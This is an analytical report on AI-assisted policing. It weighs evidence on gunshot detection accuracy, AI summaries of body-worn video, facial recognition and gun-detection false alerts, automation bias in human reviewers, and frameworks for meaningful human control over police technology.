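The system seems to save time. Police in New York reached ShotSpotter alerts in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds in June 2023, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is much smaller than the five-minute difference in publicly available data, but it could still matter to someone who is bleeding. It may also understate the benefit, since witnesses can take a while to call and many never do. A Brookings Institution study cited by the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call. But the study used ShotSpotter data to count the incidents, so any false alerts would make residents look less likely to call than they are.

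Faster arrival has not clearly led to less crime. The inspector general's office summarizes two peer-reviewed studies, one of which found that 911 calls about gunfire in St. Louis fell by about 30% after the sensors went in, while police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80%. Researchers found no significant reduction in crime that they could attribute to the sensors. The other study covered 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, though county totals could hide a local effect from sensors that cover only a few neighborhoods. Research on solving cases is mixed. In Arietti's Chicago models, gunshot detection was associated with a 7% lower clearance rate for violent crime, but it was included only as a control, and the study was not designed to measure its effect.

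The alerts also affected whom police stopped in Chicago. The inspector general's office could match 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one documented stop. It also found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert in the data. In a sample of these, many officers cited how often the area had alerts rather than a particular gunshot. Someone could therefore attract suspicion partly because sensors near their home had often gone off. If many of those alerts were wrong, the errors would keep affecting residents after officers had left each scene.

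### Does missing evidence mean there was no shot?

SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, rejects the way auditors have used these figures. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. The company also said that New York's auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. SoundThinking puts the system's accuracy at 97%, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021).

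The company is right that an unconfirmed alert can be real. A revolver doesn't eject casings, a shooter in a car may drive away with the casings, and witnesses may not want to talk to police. New York's police department adds that officers sometimes confirm a shooting later, although it doesn't keep the data needed to count these cases. It would therefore be wrong to say that 87% of New York's alerts were false.

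A ShotSpotter alert can't be used as proof of its own accuracy. In New York in June 2023, the system was right 95% of the time if every alert counts as correct unless police rule it out, but 13% of the time if only alerts confirmed by police count. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 771 alerts that nobody could classify. The higher figure is true only if officers failed to confirm 86% of real shootings, even though the contract expects ShotSpotter to locate gunfire within 25 meters. That is possible but seems unlikely.

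A city could narrow the range by setting off gunshots and fireworks at times unknown to the company's reviewers and recording which ones produced alerts. It could also check how often officers find casings after shootings they know about from a victim or a video. If they found evidence in half of those cases, a confirmation rate of 13% would suggest that about 26% of alerts were real. Until someone does this, an alert is a reasonable basis for sending a patrol car, but weak evidence against someone nearby.

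### AI on body-worn video

Newer AI models can combine sound and pictures from the same recording, a small example of sensor fusion. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested whether such models could describe police body-worn video accurately. They used 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all. Each model had to list events, such as a search or the use of a Taser, with start and end times, and to write a transcript that labeled each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

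Three of the systems used general models released in 2026. The fourth was the researchers' own hybrid, which used one model for the pictures and another for the sound. All four then used GPT-5 to sort the events into standard categories. Another AI model judged whether the recording supported each event.

| System | Reported events the recording did not support | Utterances with the wrong speaker | Event detection score (out of 100) |
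|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hybrid | 13.6% | 27.7% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 49.7 |

The detection score, F1, rises when a system finds real events and falls when it reports unsupported ones. Even with the best system, about one in seven reported events lacked adequate support, though some of these were duplicates or partly correct rather than invented. Speaker errors could do more harm, because a bystander's threat might be recorded as a suspect's. The speaker error figures also include speech that a system missed entirely.

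The hybrid was less accurate on long or noisy recordings. It scored 68.3 on recordings shorter than two minutes, 53.0 on those longer than five minutes, and 49.7 on those dominated by shouting or crowd noise. Police are especially likely to need an accurate account of long or chaotic encounters.

Adding sound helped the hybrid find events but did little to stop it from reporting unsupported ones. Its detection score rose from 56.5 with pictures alone to 63.1 with sound, while the share of its reported events that lacked support fell only from 13.9% to 13.6%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sound, because both versions used the same chapter divisions, which were based partly on the audio. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a second sensor will correct the first one's mistakes.

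The sample was small and unusual. News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, often because something serious had happened, and the models may have seen some of them in training. The AI judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 events, but only 25 of those were unsupported, too few to measure reliably how often it accepts a false event. Police have not used the hybrid system, and newer models may do better. The results are good evidence that these systems needed checking in 2026, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail on an ordinary shift.

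### From accurate parts to an accurate system

A vendor might have good test results for every component and still not know how well the whole system works. Suppose a system has to detect a gunshot, link it to a car, follow the car with a drone and point officers to the right driver, and each step works 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps succeed in about 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the errors all happen in the same difficult cases, such as on rainy nights, the figure is 90%. If they never coincide, it is 60%. The vendor can't tell which figure is right by testing each part separately.

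The other problem is that later steps receive cases they were not designed for. Engineers would probably test software that links cars to shootings on real shootings. In use, it would also receive firecrackers, and it might correctly identify a car leaving the area when no crime had occurred. New York's alerts show how large this effect could be. Suppose software named a car after each of the 940 alerts in June 2023, every real shooting involved a car, and the software picked the right one 90% of the time. If only the 122 confirmed alerts were real, it would be right about 110 times, for a precision of 12%. If all the alerts that police did not rule out were real, the same software would have a precision of 86%.

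None of the evaluations described here tested a whole chain of fusion and tasking, from the first signal to the stop. The crime center studies measured the combined effect of people, equipment and new management on crime or clearance rates, so they can't show which alerts were wrong. The gunshot audits followed alerts to the scene but did not test software that chose a car or a camera. Mustafa and Husain suggest that their video system could locate a knife in a recording and pass the image to a program that British police already use to identify knives, but they have not evaluated the combination.

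Two separate projects in Chicago came closest to a full test. The city's inspector general connected individual alerts to individual stops, and HunchLab's random choice of patrol areas let researchers measure how officers responded to the software's suggestions. A full test could combine these methods. A department would log every alert, link, drone flight and stop under one case number, and randomly withhold some lower-risk suggestions to see what happened without them. It would also have to check a sample of cases in which the software raised no alert, which police in Roermond seem not to have done.

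## Do officers and operators catch the software's mistakes?

Police departments usually rely on a person to check the software's alerts before anyone acts on them. These reviewers catch some mistakes but miss many. In London's facial recognition trials, operators rejected 16 of 42 matches, but 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were wrong. In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police still responded.

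### Trusting alerts too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to miss a real event because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) point out in *'Just like I thought'* that most of the evidence comes from aviation and health care.

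People can also develop the opposite habit of ignoring alerts when few of them need action. Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of alerts from their gun detection software since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Banner. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed every real threat.

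When true alerts are rare, a reviewer may also make the opposite mistake and forward doubtful alerts for fear of missing the one real gun, trusting the next person to check them. If that person assumes the first reviewer has already ruled out the obvious mistakes, neither of them checks the alerts closely.

Workload makes careful checking harder. Zhou and colleagues tested their tool, which flags events in video from patrol robots, on 470 minutes of footage in which actors staged incidents. Its average precision was 0.473, so slightly more than half of its alerts were wrong. The published rates imply roughly 280 false alarms, or one for every 100 seconds of video. The researchers accepted more false alarms so that the tool would miss fewer incidents. It caught roughly 110 more video segments with an incident than Gemini 2.0, the general model they built it on, and raised roughly 220 more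 false alarms.

About a third of the test segments contained an incident. Incidents would be rarer on a real patrol, which would make the reviewer's job harder. If only one segment in 100 contained an incident and the tool otherwise performed the same, about 2% of its alerts would be real. Gemini 2.0 was already an old model by 2026, and newer models would probably do better, but false alarms would still be a problem because incidents are rare.

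Time pressure probably makes reviewers more likely to do whatever takes less effort. A hurried reviewer will let more mistakes through if alerts go ahead unless someone cancels them, and will miss more real events if alerts lapse unless someone approves them.

The employees who review ShotSpotter's gunshot alerts can overrule the computer's classification of a sound, but they work under time pressure because the company promises an alert within about 60 seconds. New York's low confirmation rate doesn't measure how good these reviewers are, because it leaves out the sounds they rejected. The city's contract formula counted even false alerts as successes, which gave the company a reason to prefer reviewers who let doubtful sounds through. It is unknown whether this influenced any reviewer.

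### An experiment with Dutch police officers

Selten and colleagues tested whether police officers would trust an AI system that contradicted them. In a 2021 experiment, 124 Dutch officers read up to three short scenarios: a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing. In each, they chose between two locations from which to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modeled on one that Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the locations.

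The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation fit the officers' professional judgment. In interviews before the experiment, officers had said that ATM robbers almost always flee by highway in fast cars, so a location near the highway fit their judgment and the other location did not. The researchers also varied whether the system explained its recommendation. For the highway location, the explanation was that robbery suspects often flee by highway.

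Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were as follows:

| Recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Went against officers' judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Fit officers' judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.4 points more when it fit their judgment, a statistically significant difference. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds that they chose the recommended location, although this estimate was imprecise.

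Explanations had no statistically significant effect. The best estimate was an increase of 0.13 points, with a margin of error from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.40, so the experiment can't rule out an effect about as large as that of prior judgment.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what they already think. They also conclude that automation bias seems less of a risk in police work than in other fields. The evidence for confirmation bias is fairly good. One weakness is that, among officers who got no explanation, those who received the expected advice also trusted technology more in general. The researchers doubt that this mattered much.

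The evidence against automation bias is weaker. Officers rated even unwelcome advice about 4.9 out of 7 on average, above the midpoint. The researchers' analysis also left out a group that had received no recommendation, so the results don't show how many officers changed their choice because of the AI. Neither location was scored as correct, so the results also don't show whether officers who rejected surprising advice were catching the software's mistakes.

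The officers were also new to the system. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have long used highly reliable machines. An officer who has seen a plate reader get a thousand plates right may be much less careful with the next one than someone answering a survey about unfamiliar software.

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) summarizes earlier research on explanations, which had mixed results. In one study explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and in another they persuaded people to follow wrong advice. The paper proposes that the effect depends on the person, the task and the organization. The content of the explanation probably matters too. Officers already knew that robbers flee by highway, so that explanation gave them nothing to check. If the system had shown that a particular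 camera recorded the car at 9:42, they could have looked at the picture.

### The 42 matches in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. The software compared the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and operators in a control room decided whether each match was good enough to justify a stop. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six tests, which researchers observed from the control rooms and alongside officers on the street. In those six tests the software produced 46 matches, 42 of which the researchers could analyze.

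| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Operators judged it credible, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and an identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and an identity check showed that the match was right | 8 |

The operators' review raised the share of correct matches from 21% to 36%, if all 16 matches they rejected were wrong and the four people whom officers lost are left out. On that count, the software made 30 wrong matches and 8 right ones, and operators removed 16 of the wrong ones.

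Bayes' rule can also include the operators' review as one more signal. On the same assumptions, operators approved all of the right matches and 47% of the wrong ones, so their approval had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, compared with 18 and 12 for the two car alerts in the earlier example, which used invented numbers. The operators' true ratio may have been lower, because nobody checked the identities of the people they rejected. If four of those people were on the watchlist, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, and approval would be almost no evidence that a match was right.

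Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene" among the operators, who also judged matches inconsistently. An operator who leans toward a stop will approve doubtful matches. The task was also hard because operators saw only pairs of faces the software had already found similar, so even wrong matches probably looked plausible. They also had to decide quickly, since the person could vanish into the crowd.

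The identity check was more reliable than the operator's judgment, but it took place after officers had stopped the person. The 14 wrongly matched people were still stopped, though the check prevented their mistaken arrest.

An operator could correctly judge that two pictures showed the same person but could not tell from them whether the reason for the stop was out of date. Police had to assemble each watchlist by hand from several databases, and parts of it were obsolete. Officers sometimes stopped someone the software had flagged for a serious offense, but learned that the criminal justice system had already dealt with it. They then arrested the person for a lesser offense that probably would not have put anyone on the watchlist.

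Officers could also become suspicious of people the software had not matched. Fussey and Murray point out that someone who avoids the cameras may be protecting their privacy or declining to take part in a trial, but police may see this as a sign of guilt. Stopping such a person would have been entirely a human decision.

Six tests with 42 matches are too few to estimate error rates precisely, and the software is now at least seven years old. Current systems should make fewer wrong matches, so police would stop many fewer people by mistake. But operators would not necessarily get better at catching the remaining errors, because someone who rarely sees a wrong match has less reason to look for one.

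### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with teammates for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos, and the school's gun detection software, Omnilert, flagged what he was holding as a possible firearm. Omnilert analyzes video from existing school cameras and is not a police system, but its alerts can lead to a police stop.

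Two groups of reviewers appear to have looked at the alert before the principal acted on it. Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before school security sees them, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* The four students who were there sued in November 2026, alleging that the software was 90% confident and that the company's reviewers missed the mistake and forwarded the image, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has tested these claims. Even if the confidence figure is right, it doesn't mean there was a 90% chance of a gun, because fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required police.

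School safety staff made the second review. The school district published this timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update*:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a safe schools facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
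| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The people responsible for checking the alert caught the mistake 17 minutes before police arrived, and one of them worked with the police department. But cancelling an alert did not stop anyone else from acting on it. The state's inspector general for education found in November 2025 that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police, The Banner reported. The district says administrators outside the safety office receive these messages only for awareness. But a message that seems to show a student with a gun is hard to treat as information only, and any recipient could call for help.

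The inspector general found that the principal checked the alert by opening the link in a text message, watching the video and pausing it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation, so examining the image closely may have made the principal less likely to see it. The principal tried to reach safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after learning from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

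The information also changed as people passed it on. An uncertain computer alert, already cancelled, reached the first officer as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That report, as recorded in the district's timeline, does not mention the software or the cancellation. The students allege that officers drew guns, made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them before one explained, "it's the Omnilert." In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars had arrived.

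Omnilert expressed regret and emphasized that its system is meant to send possible threats to people for review, ABC 17 News reported. School officials said the system had worked as intended. The safety staff's review did, but the response system as a whole failed because it sent armed officers to a cancelled alert, whichever part of it the vendor supplied. In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers agree that officials cancelled the alert and place much of the blame on poor communication, which they argue let the police response continue.

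The complaint alleges that officials used the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district did have a protocol, under which the principal should have worked directly with central security staff. But the inspector general could not verify that administrators had received the training the district described, because the district provided no attendance logs. The district says it retrained administrators and its police partners that November.

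The inspector general and the company explained the false alert differently. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. Both could have contributed, but the disagreement suggests that an individual mistake can be hard to explain even after an investigation.

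The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias," because it looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race. This is weak evidence, because software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, for example if it handles some skin tones or lighting conditions less well. Testing for this would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white. The finding about the software doesn't address that question, which is about the principal's decision.

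### What operators want from an alert

Zhou and colleagues asked nine public safety professionals from Virginia to use the robot video tool to verify a reported fight, review a shift's alerts and find people or vehicles from a description. The sessions lasted 75 to 120 minutes.

All nine thought the tool reduced their work compared with watching everything, even though it missed events and raised false alarms. In the project's earlier interviews, a detective described searching three or four hours of footage for 15 seconds of useful video. Six of the nine said they could reject many false alarms at a glance, using the picture attached to each alert, an icon, the type of event, and the model's confidence and reasons.

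A glance is enough to catch an obvious mistake, but it would be less effective against a convincing lookalike and doesn't help with events the software never flags. The participants noticed that the tool tended to miss events that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture, and they treated its alerts as a starting point for their own search. This is a sensible way to catch missed events, if people still have time to search when they use the tool on an ordinary shift.

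The professionals also valued confidence ratings. One detective said that a low rating meant checking everything carefully, while a high one meant "I can rely more on the detection and just validate." Relying on the ratings this way saves effort if high-confidence alerts are usually right, but it risks automation bias if they aren't. The tool's AI model rated its own confidence as high, medium or low, and the designers cited research suggesting that language models can do this reasonably well. A police department would need to check the ratings against its own alerts before letting staff review the "high" ones less carefully.

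Several participants wanted to adjust which alerts they received, with different settings for investigators, supervisors and crime center staff. One thought a person should review AI-generated events before they reached frontline officers, so that these officers would not get too many. In Baltimore County, by contrast, the alert went to 15 people at once, which let someone act before learning what the reviewers had decided.

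They also insisted on keeping the final decision. One detective said, "AI can't testify in court; we still have to make the final call." This is good evidence of what police professionals want, but nine people's opinions after a short trial can't show how many mistakes they would catch. To measure that, researchers could plant known false alerts among real ones over several weeks and count how many each person accepted.

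### When review helps and when it adds bias

A reviewer is most useful when they have information that the software did not. An analyst who looks at the photograph behind a plate alert can see when the software has misread a B as an 8. An identity check is even better because it doesn't depend on the camera. The reviewer also needs a way to stop the response to an alert, which the safety staff in Baltimore County did not have.

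Human review adds little when the person sees only what the software saw and has no better way to interpret it. Officers in Roermond could look into a car, but they couldn't tell whether the passengers planned to steal. A second or third reviewer may also add little, because people looking at the same blurry image tend to make the same mistake, as two sensors can when they share a source of error.

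Reviewers add bias when they rely on their expectations about people instead of evidence. The Dutch experiment suggests how this could happen, since officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already believed. They would probably catch more of the software's mistakes about people they consider unlikely suspects than about people they already distrust.

This kind of review can reduce the total number of mistakes but make them less fair. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 drivers, 50 from each of two neighborhoods. Officers dismiss 40% of the alerts about drivers from the neighborhood they consider safe, but only 10% of the alerts about drivers from the other. They then wrongly stop 30 drivers from the first neighborhood and 45 from the second. A department that counted only the total would call the review a success because it prevented 25 wrongful stops. But the review also made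 wrongly flagged drivers from the second neighborhood 50% more likely to be stopped than those from the first.

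## What would meaningful human control require?

Meaningful human control means that people can understand, influence and answer for what a system does. This is a stricter standard than human review, since a person who checks an alert doesn't necessarily control what happens next. In Baltimore County, three people reviewed a false gun alert and cancelled it, but armed officers still came. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep control over the use of force but did not say exactly what that meant.

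*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define the concept and argues that having a human in the loop isn't enough. The person may control only a minor step, lack the information or options to change anything, or misjudge what the system can do. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

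Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their definition of meaningful human control from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Their definition extends this idea from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and sets two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

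### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if those facts or reasons had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The program was tracking the snow instead of the animal, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

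Suppose police are looking for the car that left a shooting, and their software sends a drone after a nearby white van. A witness then says the shooter left on foot. If the software drops the van, or lets a dispatcher drop it, the system is tracking the department's reason for following the van. If the drone keeps following because the van still has a high score, the system is tracking the score. The rules in Roermond had a similar weakness, because a car full of passengers from Germany is a sign of theft much as snow is a sign of a wolf.

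The definition leaves open whose reasons count, which could be the operator's, the police chief's or the legislature's. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. By this standard, the Chinese government may well have had control of its platform in Xinjiang, because the platform flagged the kinds of people the government wanted to find. Meaningful human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but it can't replace limits on what police may do.

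Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who was in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. They need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

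In the van example, a sergeant might have approved the drone flight. To meet the tracing condition, either the sergeant or an official who approved the software would have to know roughly how often it links the wrong car to a shooting, and accept being accountable for a mistaken pursuit. Recording a person's name in a log doesn't meet the condition if that person had no way to learn how the system fails.

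The same person must also have both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the condition. This could easily happen with gunshot sensors. A police chief who mistook New York's contract score for a measure of accuracy would be responsible for a system they misunderstood. Engineers at the company might understand it better but consider the department responsible for its use.

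### Five practical conditions

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to put in a police manual. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical framework, developed by specialists in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. Under this framework, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers need access to the right signs of trouble, and must notice them and interpret them correctly. They must then be able to act, and the action must work. The framework has been tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on policing.

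*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies tracking and tracing to drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other under human supervision. It reviews research on disaster response and military use, and its recommendations are untested working hypotheses. Together, these sources suggest five conditions for police: authority to refuse, enough time, information independent of the alert, competence, and a record of reasons.

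Authority to refuse means a person can reject an alert and the rejection stops the response. Gaube and colleagues add that people must be willing to use this authority and coordinate with others who share it. An analyst who expects punishment for missing one real shooting, but not for sending officers to ten false alarms, has little reason to reject alerts. Sharing authority can also weaken oversight. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

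Reviewers need enough time to make the check they are assigned. A department could measure how long the check takes by timing staff on past alerts. If staff need 40 seconds to compare a photograph with the original description but have only 20 seconds to respond, their approval is mostly a formality. The number of alerts also matters, since an analyst who has 40 seconds for one alert doesn't have 40 seconds for each of five that arrive together.

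A person needs independent information to correct the software rather than repeat its conclusion. In the earlier car example, two independent alerts gave a 17.8% chance that a car was linked to an offense, or odds of 216 to 999. If an officer then sees a broken taillight that a witness described, and this is 10 times as common among linked cars as among others, the odds rise to 2,160 to 999, a 68% chance. If the officer only rereads the two alerts, the chance stays at 17.8%. If the second alert added nothing to the first, the chance before the officer saw the taillight was only 1.8%, and the taillight raises it to just 15%.

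Competence therefore includes knowing how the software fails, for example that two alerts may rest on the same records. It also includes ordinary police skills. Elizabeth Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, warns about deskilling, the loss of skills and knowledge when automation takes over a job. An officer who has always had software suggest the suspect's car may struggle to tell when the suggestion is wrong. Longo makes a similar point about moral judgment, which people develop by dealing with difficult cases. A department could protect these skills by having staff work through some cases before seeing the software's answer.

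Aircraft pilots normally defer to an automatic collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots are responsible for checking beforehand, or having someone else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make this check reasonably easy. Similarly, a drone pilot should be able to find out before a shift how to cancel a flight and how often the alerts that trigger flights have been wrong.

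A record of reasons should show what the person knew when they decided, as well as what happened afterward. Longo recommends this because it helps reviewers tell whether a decision resulted from overload or lack of skill, a deliberate breach of the rules, or a reasonable disagreement about the rules. For a fused alert, the record would need to include the signals behind it, any conflicting evidence, and the officer's reason for accepting it, since a log entry showing that someone clicked "approve" would not explain why. Departments should also record refusals, because otherwise nobody can tell whether staff are rejecting the right alerts.

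### Testing the conditions on a drone and a car stop

No human is in the loop when a drone launches automatically in response to a gunshot sensor alert. But when an officer stops a car because fusion software has linked it to a shooting, the officer makes the final decision.

| Condition | Automatic drone launch | Stop on a fused alert |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Nobody can refuse the launch, but someone may be able to recall the drone | The officer can usually decline |
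| Time | None before takeoff, perhaps a minute during the flight | Often seconds, but longer if police can follow the car first |
| Independent information | None at launch; the drone's own video adds some later | Only what the officer can see, unless the alert shows its sources |
| Competence | Whoever sets the launch rule must know how often alerts are wrong | The officer must know how reliable the signals are and whether they overlap |
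| Record of reasons | The department must explain the rule and log each flight | The officer must explain why this alert justified this stop |

Judged only at takeoff, the launch fails three of these conditions, but people can exercise meaningful control before or after that moment. A commander could decide in advance that a drone may launch only after a human reviewer has classified the sound as gunfire, that it must fly straight to the location, and that it must return after a few minutes unless a pilot finds a reason to stay. The commander would have to know the sensor's record, and the pilot would need the time and authority to recall the flight.

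The sensor's record matters because it determines how often the rule would send drones to confirmed shootings. Pueblo's sensors produced more than 3,300 alerts in two years, or about 32 a week. If each alert launched a drone, and police confirmed 13% as shootings, as in New York in June 2023, about four flights a week would go to confirmed shootings and 28 to unconfirmed alerts. Some of those 28 would involve real gunfire that left no evidence. A commander might still think the flights worthwhile, but would be choosing to film many scenes where police never establish that a crime occurred.

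An automatic launch with these limits could meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Nobody outside the Montevideo project can tell whether it meets them without knowing who can cancel or recall a flight.

An officer decides whether to make the car stop. But if the patrol car's screen shows only a plate number and the words "linked to shooting", the officer can check little except that this is the right car. The software made the important judgment, that the car had something to do with the shooting. The officer has authority without the information to use it well, a situation that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say does not amount to control.

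Police could improve the stop without much new technology. The alert could show that a camera recorded the car two blocks away a minute after the gunshot, that no witness described the car, and that the car's score depends partly on an old police report. Officers could then look for evidence that supports or weakens the link between the car and the gunshot. They could also gain time by following the car themselves or with a drone, as San Francisco police did in July 2026 while planning how to approach an armed suspect. Following someone is also an intrusion, but usually a smaller one than an armed stop.

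An automatic flight with well-set limits can therefore be under more human control than a stop that an officer orders. Counting the people who approve an action is a poor way to compare systems, because the count doesn't reflect what they know or whether they can change the outcome.

### Approval, supervision and limits fixed in advance

Scholars of autonomous weapons have disagreed about when a human must decide. Some insist that a person decide shortly before each attack, while one legal scholar argues that careful planning before the weapon is deployed can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come from decisions made well beforehand, but doubt that existing planning procedures guarantee it, because commanders may follow every step and still not understand the weapon.

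Requiring a person to approve each action suits decisions that are serious and hard to undo, such as stopping a driver. The approver can prevent the harm completely and consider details that no rule anticipated. But if hundreds of alerts need approval, the department must either hire more people or give each decision less attention, and it may still advertise a human in the loop either way.

Live supervision works for slow actions that a person can interrupt. A pilot watching a drone fly to a call may have a minute to notice a problem and turn the drone around. Supervision would be much weaker for an alert sent to every patrol car, since officers could act before the supervisor finished reading it. Recalling a drone also doesn't erase what it has already filmed. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods.

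Setting limits in advance gives commanders the most time to think. They can consult lawyers and residents, test the limits on past alerts and apply them the same way on every shift. But nobody examines the individual case. Commanders who write a rule permitting drone flights to gunshot alerts may not anticipate fireworks at a religious festival or a flight route that crosses a protest.

Longo's version for drones combines the three. Software can handle navigation and mapping, but people and institutions must control the mission's purpose and boundaries, the morally important classifications, and when to escalate or intervene. For police, a sensible division would be to let software navigate within fixed limits, have a pilot supervise the flight, and require a new approval before the drone starts following a particular person. Otherwise, a flight to check on a shooting could turn into the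 pursuit of a passing driver without anyone deciding that it should. Longo similarly warns about rescue drones gradually becoming tools for surveillance or targeting.

Operators cannot meet these requirements alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs and changes the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a pilot can recall a drone that has gone to a construction site on a false gunfire alert, but someone with months of records is needed to see that one sensor reports gunfire there every weekday morning, and someone with authority over the vendor is needed to have it fixed.

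### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Even well-designed oversight may do harm if it persuades people to accept software they should reject. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that people should be able to override the software, understand it, and consider other information.

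Green argues that each requirement either doesn't help much or is very hard to meet. People often override algorithms that are right. Explanations can make people trust bad advice more, and automation bias persists after training. Departments also tend to adopt software because they expect it to outperform people in some way, and then ask those people to judge its performance, which can be harder than making the original decision.

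The second, political part of the argument is that officials can adopt unreliable software with less resistance if the public believes a person will catch the mistakes. Vendors and agencies can credit the software when things go well and blame the operator responsible for checking it when they don't. A human check can therefore leave people less protected than no check at all, if the agency could not have adopted the software without it.

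Green's best example is a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in criminal sentencing. The state supreme court allowed such scores as long as judges kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so one that never does has no purpose. The court's assurance that the sentence would have been the same therefore doesn't show whether the score was good enough to influence one.

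Green proposes institutional oversight instead of human oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed human checks work. If the algorithm violates basic rights or isn't trustworthy, the agency should not use it, with or without a person in the loop. The agency would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until it had passed a public, democratic review.

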